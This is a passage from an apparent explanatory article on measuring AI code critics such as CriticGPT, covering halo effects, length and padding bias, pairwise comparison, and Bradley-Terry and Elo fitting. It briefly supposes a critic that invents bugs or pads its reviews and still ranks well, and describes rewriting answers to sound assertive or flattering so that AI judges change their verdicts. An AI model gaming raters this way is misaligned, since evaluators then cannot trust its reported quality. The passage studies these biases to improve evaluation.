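Padding reviews with empty text raised their overall scores by about 100 Elo points, slightly more than CriticGPT's lead over human critics on naturally occurring bugs. The largest gain was in coverage, which corresponds to comprehensiveness, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. Evaluators also rated the padded reviews higher on understanding and on support for their claims. The padding may have improved evaluators' general impression and so raised every score, or evaluators may have taken length as a sign of each quality separately. The trial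 can't distinguish these explanations.

CriticGPT's raters were better able to resist padding because they had a reference bug to look for, saw other critiques next to the long one, and answered a separate question about concision. These safeguards probably reduce padding's effect on ratings, but McAleese and colleagues report no experiment with padded critiques.

### How to test for a halo

The obvious way to test whether raters judge attributes separately is to check whether the scores rise and fall together. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored ten software platforms on nine qualities, and scores on eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher. The study attributes this mainly to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each score, and concludes that the nine scores measured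 about one and a half separate qualities.

That may well be right, but correlation alone doesn't prove it, because a skilled programmer's critiques may really be both more comprehensive and more accurate than a beginner's. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interview ratings, distinguishes valid from invalid halo and warns that removing a halo can do more harm than good.

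A more careful method is to fit a statistical model that accounts for how good each text is and how strict each rater is, then check whether what remains of the scores is still correlated across attributes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for student essays scored by trained people and by AI judges. But the results depended heavily on the statistical model. The remaining correlations for the same human raters were 0.00 to 0.26 when their scores were fitted alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included the AI judges. These correlations therefore can't be compared across studies.

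Longer critiques should score better on comprehensiveness and worse on hallucinated bugs, while a halo effect would push both scores in the same direction. In the CriticGPT data, raters gave human critics better marks than the models for avoiding nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, yet preferred the models' critiques overall. So the raters were not simply repeating one impression six times, though a weaker halo effect could still have hidden part of the trade-off.

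The most convincing test is to change one quality of a text and see which scores change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied 18 kinds of targeted changes to texts and found that AI judges confused one criterion with another. For critiques, one could add a false claim to a critique that catches the reference bug. Its score for fake problems should rise, and its score for catching the reference bug should stay the same. If the second score falls, the rater isn't judging the two attributes separately.

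Another option is to have different raters score each attribute, so that they can't carry an impression over from another question on the form. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, another study of interview ratings, concludes that only separate teams or an outside measure of performance can show whether such links are real. Even with separate raters, each one reads the whole critique and may react to its tone.

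Separate raters take more time in total, because each has to understand the program first. With the earlier made-up timings, one rater takes 22 minutes to score four critiques, while six raters with one attribute each might take 132 minutes in total. Scoring attributes separately costs much less with AI judges. When Sunkavalli had them score each quality of an essay in a separate request, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time as its main method for the same reason. With human raters, a compromise is to use separate raters on a small sample and see whether the critics' ranking on each attribute changes.

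One could also ask only which critique is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote versions of each document at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers either scored them against a detailed list of criteria or compared them in pairs. The direct comparisons favored the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the scores, and took less than half as long. Versions of different intended quality received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

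But the better versions were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length may account for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them. The lawyers also scored one document at a time, while CriticGPT's raters see all four critiques as they score each attribute, which should make small differences easier to see.

An overall preference can also hide the most important faults. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers for overall scores and another to mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the overall scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. If raters of critiques have similar priorities, a critic could invent bugs and lose little in the overall ranking, and the invention would show up only in answers to the separate question about fake problems.

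## Why comparing critiques of the same problem reduces noise

A strict programmer may give a critique a 2 for comprehensiveness where a lenient one gives it a 4, but both can still agree on which of two critiques is better. A comparison uses only which critique the rater scored higher, so a 2 beats a 1 regardless of what a 2 means to that rater. McAleese and colleagues use comparisons because people's ratings are "more consistent within a comparison than globally". A little algebra shows how much this can help.

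### What cancels within a task

Write the score that rater $r$ gives to critic $c$'s critique of problem $p$ as

$$y_{cpr} = m + a_c + b_p + g_r + e_{cpr}$$

where $m$ is the average score. The critic effect $a_c$ is what researchers want to know: how far this critic's scores tend to lie above or below the average. The problem effect $b_p$ is high for a program whose bug is so obvious that every critic does well. The rater effect $g_r$ is high for a lenient rater. The residual $e_{cpr}$ is everything else, such as a critic's luck with one program or a rater's lapse of attention.

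Suppose one rater scores critic A on one problem, and a different rater scores critic B on another problem. The difference between the two scores is

$$(a_A - a_B) + (b_p - b_q) + (g_r - g_s) + (e - e').$$

If the same rater scores both critics on the same problem, the problem and rater effects cancel:

$$(a_A - a_B) + (e - e').$$

When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add. As a made-up example, suppose the problem effects and rater effects each have a variance of 1, and the residuals have a variance of 0.5. The difference between two critics' scores then has a variance of $2 \times (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 5$ if the scores come from different raters and problems, but only $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ if they share both. Sharing only the problem or only the rater gives 3. To estimate the gap between the critics with a standard error of 0.1 points, researchers would need 500 pairs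 of scores from different raters and problems, but only 100 pairs that share both.

The same saving is available when two AI models answer the same test questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The general formula is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

In the example, each score has a variance of 2.5 and the covariance is 2, so the result is again 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" because researchers need no extra data. But some of the same questions must be hard for both models. If critic A were good at finding security bugs and critic B at finding arithmetic ones, their scores might not rise and fall together from program to program. Using the same problem for both critics would then reduce noise only slightly, though using the same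 rater would still help.

Noise also affects the preference rate. Suppose critic A is truly half a point better than B and the noise follows a bell curve. Within a task, A's critique scores higher 69% of the time, which is an Elo lead of 140. If researchers compared scores from random raters and problems, A's would be higher only 59% of the time, for a lead of 62. So one study may find a bigger Elo gap than another between the same critics just because its raters were more careful.

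### What the sign adds

The CriticGPT procedure subtracts one score from another and then keeps only the sign of the difference. In the example, all of the noise reduction comes from the subtraction, so researchers could get the same benefit by averaging the differences.

Keeping only the sign of the score difference also prevents raters who spread their scores widely from counting more than others. One rater might give two critiques a 2 and a 6, while a more cautious rater gives them a 3 and a 4. Averaging the differences would give the first rater's opinion four times the weight of the second's, whereas keeping only the sign counts each as one win.

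Raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. Each expert judged only one of three kinds of painting, so the paintings may explain some of the spread. But the experts differed this much even though all of them had studied reference paintings for the score levels beforehand and could look at them again while rating.

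Using only the sign of the difference between two critiques' scores doesn't remove every effect of the rating scale. A rater who uses only the middle of the scale will give equal scores to critiques that another rater would separate.

### What does not cancel

A rater may prefer one critic's style. Some programmers want a short list of faults, and others want each fault explained. This preference affects the rater's score for that critic but not for the other, so it remains when one score is subtracted from the other.

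Suppose a rater's taste adds a variance of 0.25 to each critic's scores. If one rater does 100 tasks, the residuals average out but the rater's taste does not, and the variance of the average difference is $0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51$. If 100 raters do one task each, it is $1.5/100 = 0.015$. An average over 100 tasks from one rater is therefore about as precise as an average over one task from each of three raters.

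A bias that all raters share is worse, because adding raters doesn't remove it either. If every rater slightly overrates long critiques, more comparisons will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. The other critiques in the task can also shift a rater's view of each one.

### Five ways to rate a chatbot

To support their claim about consistency, McAleese and colleagues cite *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which compared five ways for crowd workers to rate chatbots. The study tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot against three variants: the same bot without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version without the final training on conversations.

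In three of the methods, workers chose directly between two replies at each turn of a chat, between two whole conversations people had with the bots, or between two conversations in which each bot talked to itself. In the other two, a worker talked to a single bot and either marked each reply or scored the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. To get win rates from these ratings, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of two bots at random and counted how often the main bot's was higher.

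The table shows how often the main bot won when workers were asked which bot, or which reply, they would prefer in a long conversation.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller bot | Against the bot without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between self-conversations | 82% | 55% | 66% |
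| Mark each reply of one bot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score one bot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues expected the main bot to be better than all three opponents, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. A different method came first in each column, and they concluded that there was "no clear winner across the board". The win rates also depend on how the turns are counted. The figures for choosing at each turn leave out the first turn and count the bot that won most of the remaining turns as the winner of the conversation. Counting every turn equally gives 63%, 48% and 80%.

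Choosing between two replies is the method closest to CriticGPT's comparison task, because both replies answer the same message. This method was far ahead in the comparison with the bot without conversation training, whose replies often made little sense in context. In the comparison with the smaller bot, it did no better than chance. Smith and colleagues suggest that small differences like this one may show only over a whole conversation. Comparing critiques of a single program could likewise miss differences between critics. For example, if a critic makes the same false complaint about every program, a rater who sees only one program can't tell that the complaint is repeated.

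There was also no independent check on which bot was better. A method that makes workers favor long replies would look very sensitive in the first column, and Smith and colleagues think that seeing two bots side by side made the difference in length more obvious.

In the study, ratings of single bots depended heavily on the day Smith and colleagues collected them, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers collected ratings for all four bots at the same time. Comparing one critic's average score from March with another's from June is therefore unreliable. But the study does not show that direct comparison is always more sensitive than scoring.

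### Lawyers comparing documents

*JudgmentBench*, the study in which lawyers either scored or compared legal documents written by AI, seems to favor comparison much more strongly. For each of the 30 tasks, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three quality levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores.

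Individual lawyers could be unreliable even though the correlation was 0.908. Two judgments about the same task and the same two quality levels agreed only 55.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The lawyers usually read different versions of the documents, which probably lowered their agreement.

The two results are consistent. Single comparisons favored the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, so two independent comparisons would agree in $0.669^2 + 0.331^2 = 55.7\%$ of cases, almost exactly the observed agreement rate. Each pair of levels in each task had about 17 comparisons, and a majority of 17 such judgments would be right about 93% of the time. Many weak judgments can therefore produce a good ranking if the raters don't make the same mistakes.

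Pooling helped the scores much less, although there were about as many of them. If the scoring criteria reward something other than the intended quality, collecting more scores only makes the wrong ranking more certain. So the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 may be due to these particular criteria as much as to any general weakness of scoring.

The intended quality is also open to question. Yang and colleagues created the three levels by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, such as precision and completeness. The document meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended ranking far more often than the lawyers did.

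To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document in 300 comparisons with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Some of this drop may be legitimate, since a longer version can contain more useful analysis. But pooling would not remove any part of it caused by a bias toward length.

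### The same experts, both ways

A cleaner test keeps the raters and the items the same and changes only how the raters judge. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three professional translators judged each machine translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and just chose the better of the two.

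The table gives their agreement on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Languages | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In all three settings, each person judged both translations of the same text, so that person's strictness and the text's difficulty cancel out. Any remaining gain in agreement must come from seeing the translations together. This gain was small for Chinese and larger for German, and agreement stayed low throughout.

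Song and colleagues also found a likely reason for this. Two translations of a sentence often contain the same error. When translators worked on one translation at a time, they marked a shared error consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese and 45% for German. When translators saw both translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. In terms of the earlier formula, seeing both translations shrank the residuals or made them cancel.

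CriticGPT's raters do something close to marking errors side by side, since they score each critique while the others are in view. If two critiques make the same doubtful claim about a program, a rater who sees both together will probably judge the claim the same way twice, while a rater who reads them a week apart may accept it once and reject it once.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar advantage with paintings. Experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared the same paintings in pairs. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

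That test favored comparisons, because each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per quality but received only one rating from each expert. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted each expert's ratings into wins, ties and losses for the same pairs of paintings. Agreement beyond chance was still higher for the real comparisons (0.373) than for the ones derived from ratings (0.306), though the advantage was smaller than in the first test. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since the experts always did the comparisons second.

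The comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours of the experts' time versus about 7 for the ratings. Yang and colleagues found comparison faster because they had only three documents per task, which make three pairs. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, of which Zhao and colleagues used half. CriticGPT's procedure avoids most of this extra time by deriving the pairs from scores.

### When comparison makes a bias worse

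Putting two texts side by side makes small differences easier to see, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open models from 2024 as judges. The judges first chose the better answer in each pair of chatbot answers. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judges chose again.

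The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases. When they instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order reversed in only about 9%.

Fewer reversals are not always better, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would never reverse anything. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When the answer that broke the instructions sounded assertive, the judges got much worse at picking the correct answer in direct comparisons, but their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. When both answers followed all the instructions, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

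The bias also affected Elo scores. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated the ranking. Those chatbots climbed sharply when the Elo scores came from direct comparisons, but moved less when they came from separate ratings converted into wins and losses.

CriticGPT's method combines features of these two, because its raters give scores but can see the other critiques. This bias probably affects their ratings of overall quality more than their answers about the reference bug, which can be right or wrong. People may also react differently from small AI judges. To find out, researchers could make some critiques more assertive without changing their claims, then have some raters score them alone and others score them alongside three more.

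### Size and absolute level

Recording only which critique scored higher discards the size of the difference. Suppose critic A scores one point higher than B for comprehensiveness on eight tasks out of ten, and B scores six points higher on the other two because it catches a serious bug that A misses. A's preference rate is 80%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 241 points, but B's average score is 0.4 points higher. B is the better choice for a team that cares mostly about serious bugs.

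Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that this loss matters only if the scores reliably measured the size of the difference. In one example from the paper they did not, and the order of the scores was more useful than their values. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 480 answers that a stronger model, GPT-5, had also scored. The judge gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85, and the correlation between its scores and GPT-5's was only 0.39. But when the judge gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time.

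Agreement was higher, at 84.6%, for answers to the same prompt. This is only weak support for comparing answers to the same problem, because there were just 26 pairs, and in 18 of them one answer came from a deliberately unhelpful model. The judge got all 18 of those right, but only four of the other eight.

Comparisons also can't show whether any of the critics is good. Critiques scored 1 and 2 produce the same preference as critiques scored 6 and 7, so a critic can rank first without being useful. Sood notes that win rates are not enough when a decision depends on an absolute threshold. For instance, a company that wants to run a critic on every code change needs to know how often the critic reports false bugs, but an Elo score for hallucinated bugs only compares it with other critics.

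Zhao and colleagues restored an absolute scale by using fixed points, which were paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They used two statistical methods to convert the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two methods' scores differed by 0.16 on average with the fixed points and by 0.28 without them. Researchers could do the same for critics by including a few critiques of known quality in every test.

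A simpler remedy is to report the raters' original answers alongside the Elo scores, as McAleese and colleagues do for several attributes. Preferences alone could have shown that CriticGPT had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT, but not that the absolute rate of these faults was "still quite high", as they report.

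## Fitting Elo scores to the preferences

The raters' choices give a preference rate for each pair of critics. Four critics make six pairs and ten make 45, and the rates are rarely perfectly consistent with one another. Elo scores summarize these rates with one number per critic.

In an invented example, raters compare three critics, judging each pair 100 times. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as in the CriticGPT study, though ties can be handled in other ways.

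| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties | Preference rate | Elo lead from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 | 25 | 20 | 65% | 108 |
| B against C | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 70 |
| A against C | 62 | 18 | 20 | 72% | 164 |

The order is clearly A, B, C, but the gaps are inconsistent. If A is 108 points above B and B is 70 above C, A should be 178 above C, but the direct comparison gives 164. No three scores can reproduce all three rates, so researchers have to look for the scores that fit them best.

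### The Bradley-Terry model

McAleese and colleagues estimate the chance that a rater prefers critic A, with score $R_A$, to critic B, with score $R_B$, as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 in a different notation. They gave each competitor a positive strength $\pi$ and set

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}.$$

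A competitor twice as strong as another thus wins two times out of three. Substituting $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ and dividing the top and bottom by $\pi_A$ gives the Elo formula. According to Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and called the strengths *Spielstärken*, "playing strengths".

The formula uses an S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, partly for convenience. Assuming instead that the noise in each comparison follows a bell curve leads to a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice of curve hardly matters for critics. If A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 73.6% of the time, and the bell curve 73.8%.

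Statistical software often uses natural logarithms instead of powers of ten. Multiplying such a strength by $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this constant. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write that the Chatbot Arena website multiplies its strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which they call "purely cosmetic". But multiplying by 400 is right only for strengths in powers of ten. With natural logarithms, a 400-point lead would mean odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, so comparing Elo gaps between studies requires knowing which scale each one used.

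### Observed wins minus expected wins

The usual way to choose the scores is maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores under which the observed results are most probable. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times critic $i$ beat critic $j$, with ties as halves, and let $P_{ij}$ be the model's chance of such a win. The logarithm of the probability of all the results, or log-likelihood, is

$$\ell = \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \log P_{ij}.$$

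Each win adds the logarithm of its predicted probability to the log-likelihood, so an unexpected result lowers the log-likelihood a lot and an expected one lowers it only slightly. If all three critics in the example have equal scores, every predicted probability is one half and the log-likelihood is −207.9. The best-fitting scores raise it to −191.4.

To find them, one needs to know how the log-likelihood changes when a single critic's score goes up. If critics $i$ and $j$ met $n_{ij}$ times, the derivative is

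$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_i} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\left(\sum_j W_{ij} - \sum_j n_{ij} P_{ij}\right).$$

The first sum is the number of comparisons the critic won, and the second is the number the model predicts it would win. The critic's score needs to go up if it won more than predicted and down if it won fewer. The best-fitting scores make the two numbers equal for every critic.

In the example, A won 65 + 72 = 137 comparisons, B won 95 and C won 68. The fit puts A about 103 points above B and B about 66 above C.

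| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 64.4% |
| B against C | 60% | 59.4% |
| A against C | 72% | 72.6% |

None of the three predictions is exact, but each model's total expected wins equal its actual total. For example, A was expected to win 64.4 + 72.6 = 137 comparisons, and it won 137.

When every pair of critics meets equally often, as here, the Elo scores rank the critics in the same order as their total wins, and the fit adds only the distances between their scores. The fit matters more when some critics have met easier opponents. If B had met C 900 times instead of 100, with the same 60% success, B's overall win rate would rise from 47.5% to 57.5% without B getting any better. B's Elo score would barely move, because the fit accounts for C's weakness.

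In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared Bradley-Terry scores with plain win rates on two sets of votes about language models. The correlation between the rankings they produced was 0.98 in a controlled test, where each of 11 models took part in just over 500 comparisons. It was 0.91 in data from Chatbot Arena, where one model had 954 comparisons and another had 30,416.

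### What BFGS does

No general formula gives the best scores, so a computer has to search for them. McAleese and colleagues used BFGS, a general-purpose method for finding the highest or lowest point of a smooth function. It is named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, who each published it in 1970.

BFGS needs a starting point, the value of the function and its slope in each direction. In the example, it might start with all three scores at zero. Each critic's expected number of wins is then 100. A won 37 more than that, B 5 fewer and C 32 fewer, so the first step raises A's score a lot, lowers B's slightly and lowers C's a lot.

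The slope gives the direction of a step but not its length, so BFGS tries a step and shortens it if the log-likelihood doesn't rise enough. Suppose the accepted step gives scores of +86 for A, −12 for B and −74 for C. A's expected number of wins is then 135.3, which is 1.7 fewer than it won. Raising A's score by 86 points closed 35.3 wins of the 37-win gap, so about 4 more points should close the rest. That would give A a score of about 90, and the exact answer is 91.

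BFGS chooses each step by comparing the slopes before and after the previous step and estimating how quickly the slope changes, which is called the curvature. With several critics, it has to estimate this for all the scores together, because raising A's score also changes the expected number of wins for B and C. It therefore keeps a table of estimated curvatures and updates it after every step. It stops when the slopes are close to zero.

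A simpler method that always followed the slope would work poorly on uneven data. The slope is much steeper for a critic with thousands of comparisons than for one with twenty, so a step size that suits one is far too large or too small for the other. Newton's method avoids this by calculating the curvature exactly, but Newman notes that the time for each step grows with the cube of the number of competitors. With only a handful of critics, this isn't a problem, and nearly any method would work.

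The choice of method affects only the speed, because the log-likelihood has at most one peak. Newman tested two other methods on artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. Both arrived at the same scores, but Zermelo's original procedure needed an average of 1,270 rounds of calculation, while Newman's own needed 12.

### Updating after each game

Chess federations adjust both players' ratings after each game because games arrive one at a time and players improve and decline. Judge Arena used the same rule, multiplying the difference between the actual and the expected result by a step size, $K$, of 32.

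The chess rule and the batch fit both use observed wins minus expected wins. The batch fit finds scores at which these differences add up to zero over all games, while the chess rule adjusts the ratings after each game and never revisits earlier ones, so its final ratings depend on the order of the games. For example, if critics A and B start with equal ratings, $K = 32$, and A wins the first two comparisons and B the last two, A finishes 11 points behind B. If B wins the first two and A the last two, A finishes 11 points ahead. A batch fit gives them equal scores in both cases.

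More comparisons don't remove this problem, because each new result moves the ratings by up to $K$ points. If two equally good critics were compared indefinitely with $K = 32$, a rough calculation shows that the difference between their ratings would typically drift about 75 points to either side of zero. With $K = 4$, it would drift about 26 points. But a small $K$ also makes the ratings slow to reach the right level. With $K = 1$, two critics that start with equal ratings need about 240 comparisons before the ratings reflect half of a modest difference in their true strengths.

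*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated results for language models. In one simulation, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, so B's true lead over C was 7 points. With $K = 16$ and a single order of games, B finished 67 points ahead of C. Shuffling the same results 100 times and averaging the ratings reduced the lead to 8 points. With $K = 1$, however, B was still 19 points behind C after the same averaging, probably because the ratings had not had time to settle. Shuffling therefore doesn't correct for a poor choice of $K$.

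Averaging ratings over many random orders may not fully remove the effect of order. Daynauth and colleagues twice averaged ratings over 10,000 random orders of the same data, and two models still got different ranks in the two runs.

Chatbot Arena started with chess-style updating and averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes to steady them. In December 2023, the site's team switched to a batch Bradley-Terry fit, citing its complete history of votes and the fact that most of the models did not change. *Chatbot Arena* reports that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, so the main gain was in the error margins. The company that now runs the site still uses a Bradley-Terry fit, in a software package described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models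 by updating their ratings after each verdict from an AI judge, and also reports a Bradley-Terry fit because it does not depend on the order of the verdicts.

But when Daynauth and colleagues used three-quarters of the Chatbot Arena data to predict the rest, chess-style ratings did better than the batch fit, with an accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1 against 0.82. This is a little surprising, because both methods use the same formula to turn scores into predictions. They attribute the difference to the uneven numbers of comparisons, which they think led the batch fit to overrate models that win most of their games. In the controlled test, both methods scored 0.87. They still advise against chess-style updating because its results vary so much with $K$, and recommend Bradley-Terry for balanced data. For large, uneven data they prefer Glicko, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each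 rating is and changes uncertain ratings faster.

An evaluation of critics is usually closer to the controlled test, since researchers choose which critics to pair and can give each pair a similar number of comparisons. The batch fit also suits AI critics because AI models "don't change between releases", as Daynauth says in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*.

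Some critics do change, however. Human programmers may get better at writing critiques over several months, and a company may update a product without notice. A batch fit would give such a critic one score for the whole period. It is safer to treat each version as a separate critic, as Chatbot Arena did when it split the votes for GPT-4 between the March 2023 version, which scored 1201, and the June version, which scored 1152.

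### Why the scores need an anchor

The formula contains only the difference $R_B - R_A$, so adding 500 points to every critic's score changes none of the predictions. The data therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores. Researchers have to anchor the scores, for example by setting one critic's score to zero, or by setting the average to zero or a round number.

With the average fixed at 1,000, the three critics in the example score 1091, 988 and 922. With C fixed at zero, they score 169, 66 and 0, which is the same result because the gaps between the critics are the same. A score of 1091 in one study and 1050 in another therefore do not show which critic is better, unless the studies share at least one critic that can link them. Adding a very weak critic to a test with a fixed average also raises the other critics' scores without changing the gaps between them.

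The anchor does affect how precise the scores look. Suppose three critics are equally good, and A and B have met 1,000 times, but each has met C only 20 times. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lies from the truth, is then about 11 points for the gap between A and B and 55 for the gap between either of them and C. If C is the anchor, its score has no error by definition, and the scores of A and B each have an error of about 55 points. A reader would think A and B were poorly measured, even though the error on the gap between them is only about 11 points. If the average is the anchor, the errors are about 19 points for A and B and 37 for C.

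Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that fixing the average score minimizes the total variance of the scores, and recommend it for this reason. Setting the human critics' score to zero can be natural, since many readers want to know how a model compares with people, but human critics should then take part in many comparisons. Reporting the error of each important gap between scores directly also helps, because that error doesn't depend on the anchor.

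### Critics that never lose

Fitting Elo scores lets us estimate the gap between two critics that were never compared directly, as long as other critics connect them. If A was compared only with B, and B was also compared with C, the model estimates A's lead over C by adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C. This is useful when there are too many critics to compare every pair. But both comparisons should use similar programs and raters, since a lead on easy bugs may not carry over to hard ones.

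If the critics fall into two sets that were never compared with each other, the gap in Elo scores between the sets is arbitrary. For example, a company might compare two versions of its critic in one test and two groups of programmers in another. The scores would fit the data just as well if both versions of the critic had 1,000 more points.

The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the best scores exist and are unique exactly when, for every way of dividing the critics into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

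Suppose critic D has been compared only with A and won all ten comparisons. If D's lead is 400 points, the model gives ten straight wins a probability of 39%. At 800 points it is 91%, and at 1,200 it is 99%. A bigger lead always fits better, so there is no best score. A search method like BFGS will still stop once the slope is close enough to zero, so the score it returns depends on the program's stopping rule.

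*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that an undefeated competitor gets an infinite score even when the comparisons connect everyone. Adding opponents doesn't make an undefeated critic's score finite if it beats them too. The same can happen to a group. If two strong critics sometimes beat each other but never lose to the rest, the gap between the two is well defined, but the gap between them and the rest is infinite. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* shows that these infinite scores are a case of a familiar problem in logistic regression called separation.

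The usual fix is to add a penalty for extreme scores, so that widening a lead eventually increases the penalty more than it improves the fit. In a version Newman describes, each critic gets two imaginary comparisons with an average critic, one won and one lost. In the example of D and A, this keeps D's lead finite, though it still grows with the evidence, from about 480 points after ten straight wins to about 830 after a hundred. When critics have plenty of real wins and losses, the imaginary ones have little effect. In the example with 100 comparisons per pair, they reduce A's lead over B by less than a point.

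Another version adds a small number of wins, $\varepsilon$, to both sides of each pair. An older form of this method added $\varepsilon$ even to pairs that had never met. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, shows that the ranking can then depend on the choice of $\varepsilon$. In an example with four competitors, changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 swapped second and third place. Yan adds $\varepsilon$ only to pairs that have met, and in the same example the ranking stayed the same for six values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 2.

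But the gaps changed with $\varepsilon$. The first competitor had beaten the third-placed one in their only game. Converted to Elo points, its lead over that competitor was about 1,200 with the smallest $\varepsilon$ and 70 with the largest. When a critic has no losses, its exact score therefore depends more on the penalty than on the critic, and its win record, such as ten out of ten, is more informative.

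A penalty also hides gaps in the comparisons. Angelopoulos and colleagues include one partly to guarantee a unique solution, but if two groups of critics were never compared with each other, this solution centers each group's scores on zero. The groups then look equally good on average, even though the data don't show this. It is therefore worth checking that the comparisons connect all the critics before fitting the scores.

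McAleese and colleagues don't mention a penalty when they describe the fit. They probably didn't need one for the overall scores, given their preference rates.

### From points to win rates

The formula turns any lead into an expected preference rate.

| Elo lead | Expected preference rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
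| 300 | 85% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

When Elo leads are added, the corresponding odds multiply. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A leads C by 200 points, and its odds of being preferred to C are 1.8 times 1.8, or about 3.2 to 1. Win percentages don't combine so simply. One percentage point equals about 7 Elo points near 50%, but about 19 near 90%.

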